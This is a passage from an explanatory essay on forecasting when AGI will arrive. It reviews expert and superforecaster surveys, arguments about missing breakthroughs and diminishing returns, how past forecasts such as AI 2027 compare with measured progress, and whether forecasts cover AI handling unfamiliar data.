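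METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that as much progress as occurred in the six years from 2018 to 2024 would soon take only two years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the median was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. The forecast rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so these forecasters considered a threefold acceleration unlikely even if AI became that capable. With so few participants, a couple of different answers could have moved the medians noticeably.

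Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks of AI. The researchers disagreed about timing, and academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company staff know more about what the newest systems can do, but they have a stronger motive to believe in them.

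The strongest reply to the sceptics is that AI could also learn to manage ambiguous goals and predict which experiments are worth running, which might shrink the 40% of the work that it can't speed up today. There is still little evidence for this. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed because of poor judgement, and faster coding would not have helped them.

### Late dates: missing breakthroughs and diminishing returns

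People who expect AGI to arrive late usually think something important is missing from current AI, such as long-term memory or the ability, which AlphaStar lacked, to learn a skill with as little practice as people need. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a small Cybernews poll in which many researchers shared this view. Of the 103 who answered in October 2026, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% thought current methods are enough.

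A forecaster can accept all the benchmark results and still give a date decades away, because AGI may depend on breakthroughs, which don't follow a trend line. If a necessary discovery has a 5% chance of happening in any given year, it takes 14 years before it is more likely than not to have happened. If AGI needs two such discoveries, one after the other, it takes 34 years, or until 2060 if we count from 2026.

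Nobody knows whether the 5% figure is right, though, and thousands of well-funded researchers are working on memory and learning. A system might also meet a definition of AGI without the breakthrough. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is based on a system's performance and cost, so it would allow a system that learns inefficiently but has already been trained on nearly every task, or one that relies on good notes for its memory. In the Cybernews poll, 66% of the researchers thought that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% of the researchers must hold this view and also think that AGI needs, or needed, a fundamental breakthrough, so some don't see the need for a breakthrough as a reason to expect a long wait.

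Diminishing returns are a separate reason to expect AGI later. Past progress depended on rapidly growing inputs, especially computing power, and inputs can't grow rapidly forever. A training budget that triples every year is 243 times larger after five years, so a company that starts with $1 billion would need $243 billion. If progress depends on that growth, it has to slow when the money or electricity runs out. The usual reply is that better algorithms get more from the same computer, and that AI may help find them. How much this helps depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, which no one has measured well enough to settle when AGI will arrive.

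### How past forecasts have done

Experts have repeatedly underestimated progress on specific tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament of 172 questions with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts gave this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, and it happened in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). A single surprise is weak evidence, because events with a probability of 2.3% do sometimes happen.

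The institute's more recent forecasts had the same fault. In the spring of 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Claude Mythos Preview came close to both figures with more than seven months of the year left.

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers forecast that machines would be able to do every task by 2061. The forecast moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, a shift of 17 years between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. Forecasters who use all the available evidence well should revise their dates in both directions, so a run of large moves in one direction suggests that the researchers updated too slowly. However, the samples differed from year to year, and the newest answers are nearly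 two years old.

Forecasts that started with early dates have tended to be too early. In spring 2023, forecasters on Metaculus expected weakly general AI in about two years, and in July 2026 it was still about two years away. Their date for the harder question was about 2031 at the end of 2024 and has since slipped to October 2032. The date for weakly general AI may have slipped partly because nobody has put a single system through all four tests.

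Events have also moved more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when its authors began writing. In the scenario, a superhuman coder appears in March 2027, 23 months after publication. When the authors graded its predictions for 2025, they found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the superhuman coder would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028, close to Kokotajlo's current forecast of mid-2028 for the similar automated coder.

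These records are compatible because experts were too pessimistic about scores on defined tests, while the early forecasts were too optimistic about systems that could do a whole job or pass a varied set of tests. Anyone correcting the 2050 estimate for the panel's past pessimism should therefore move it earlier, but by less than the benchmark results alone would suggest.

### Whether any forecast asks about new kinds of data

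None of the four forecasts directly predicts when AI will be able to take an unfamiliar set of measurements and decide which features matter. An automated coder would need this ability only where software work requires it. Metaculus's closest requirement is learning to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from the picture on the screen, but the game has been public since the 1980s, so developers can prepare for it.

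The broader definitions include the ability only indirectly, since machines that do every task better than people would have to do this one better too. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is less strict, because a system can fail a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. If a statistician has 20 equally important tasks, two of which are choosing what to measure and deciding how to group the results, a system could fail both and still count as AGI.

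AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) came closer with its list of 39 narrower tasks, including recognising new kinds of object from a few labelled pictures and working out the equations that govern a virtual world. The second task requires a system to find structure that nobody has pointed out, though the equations certainly exist.
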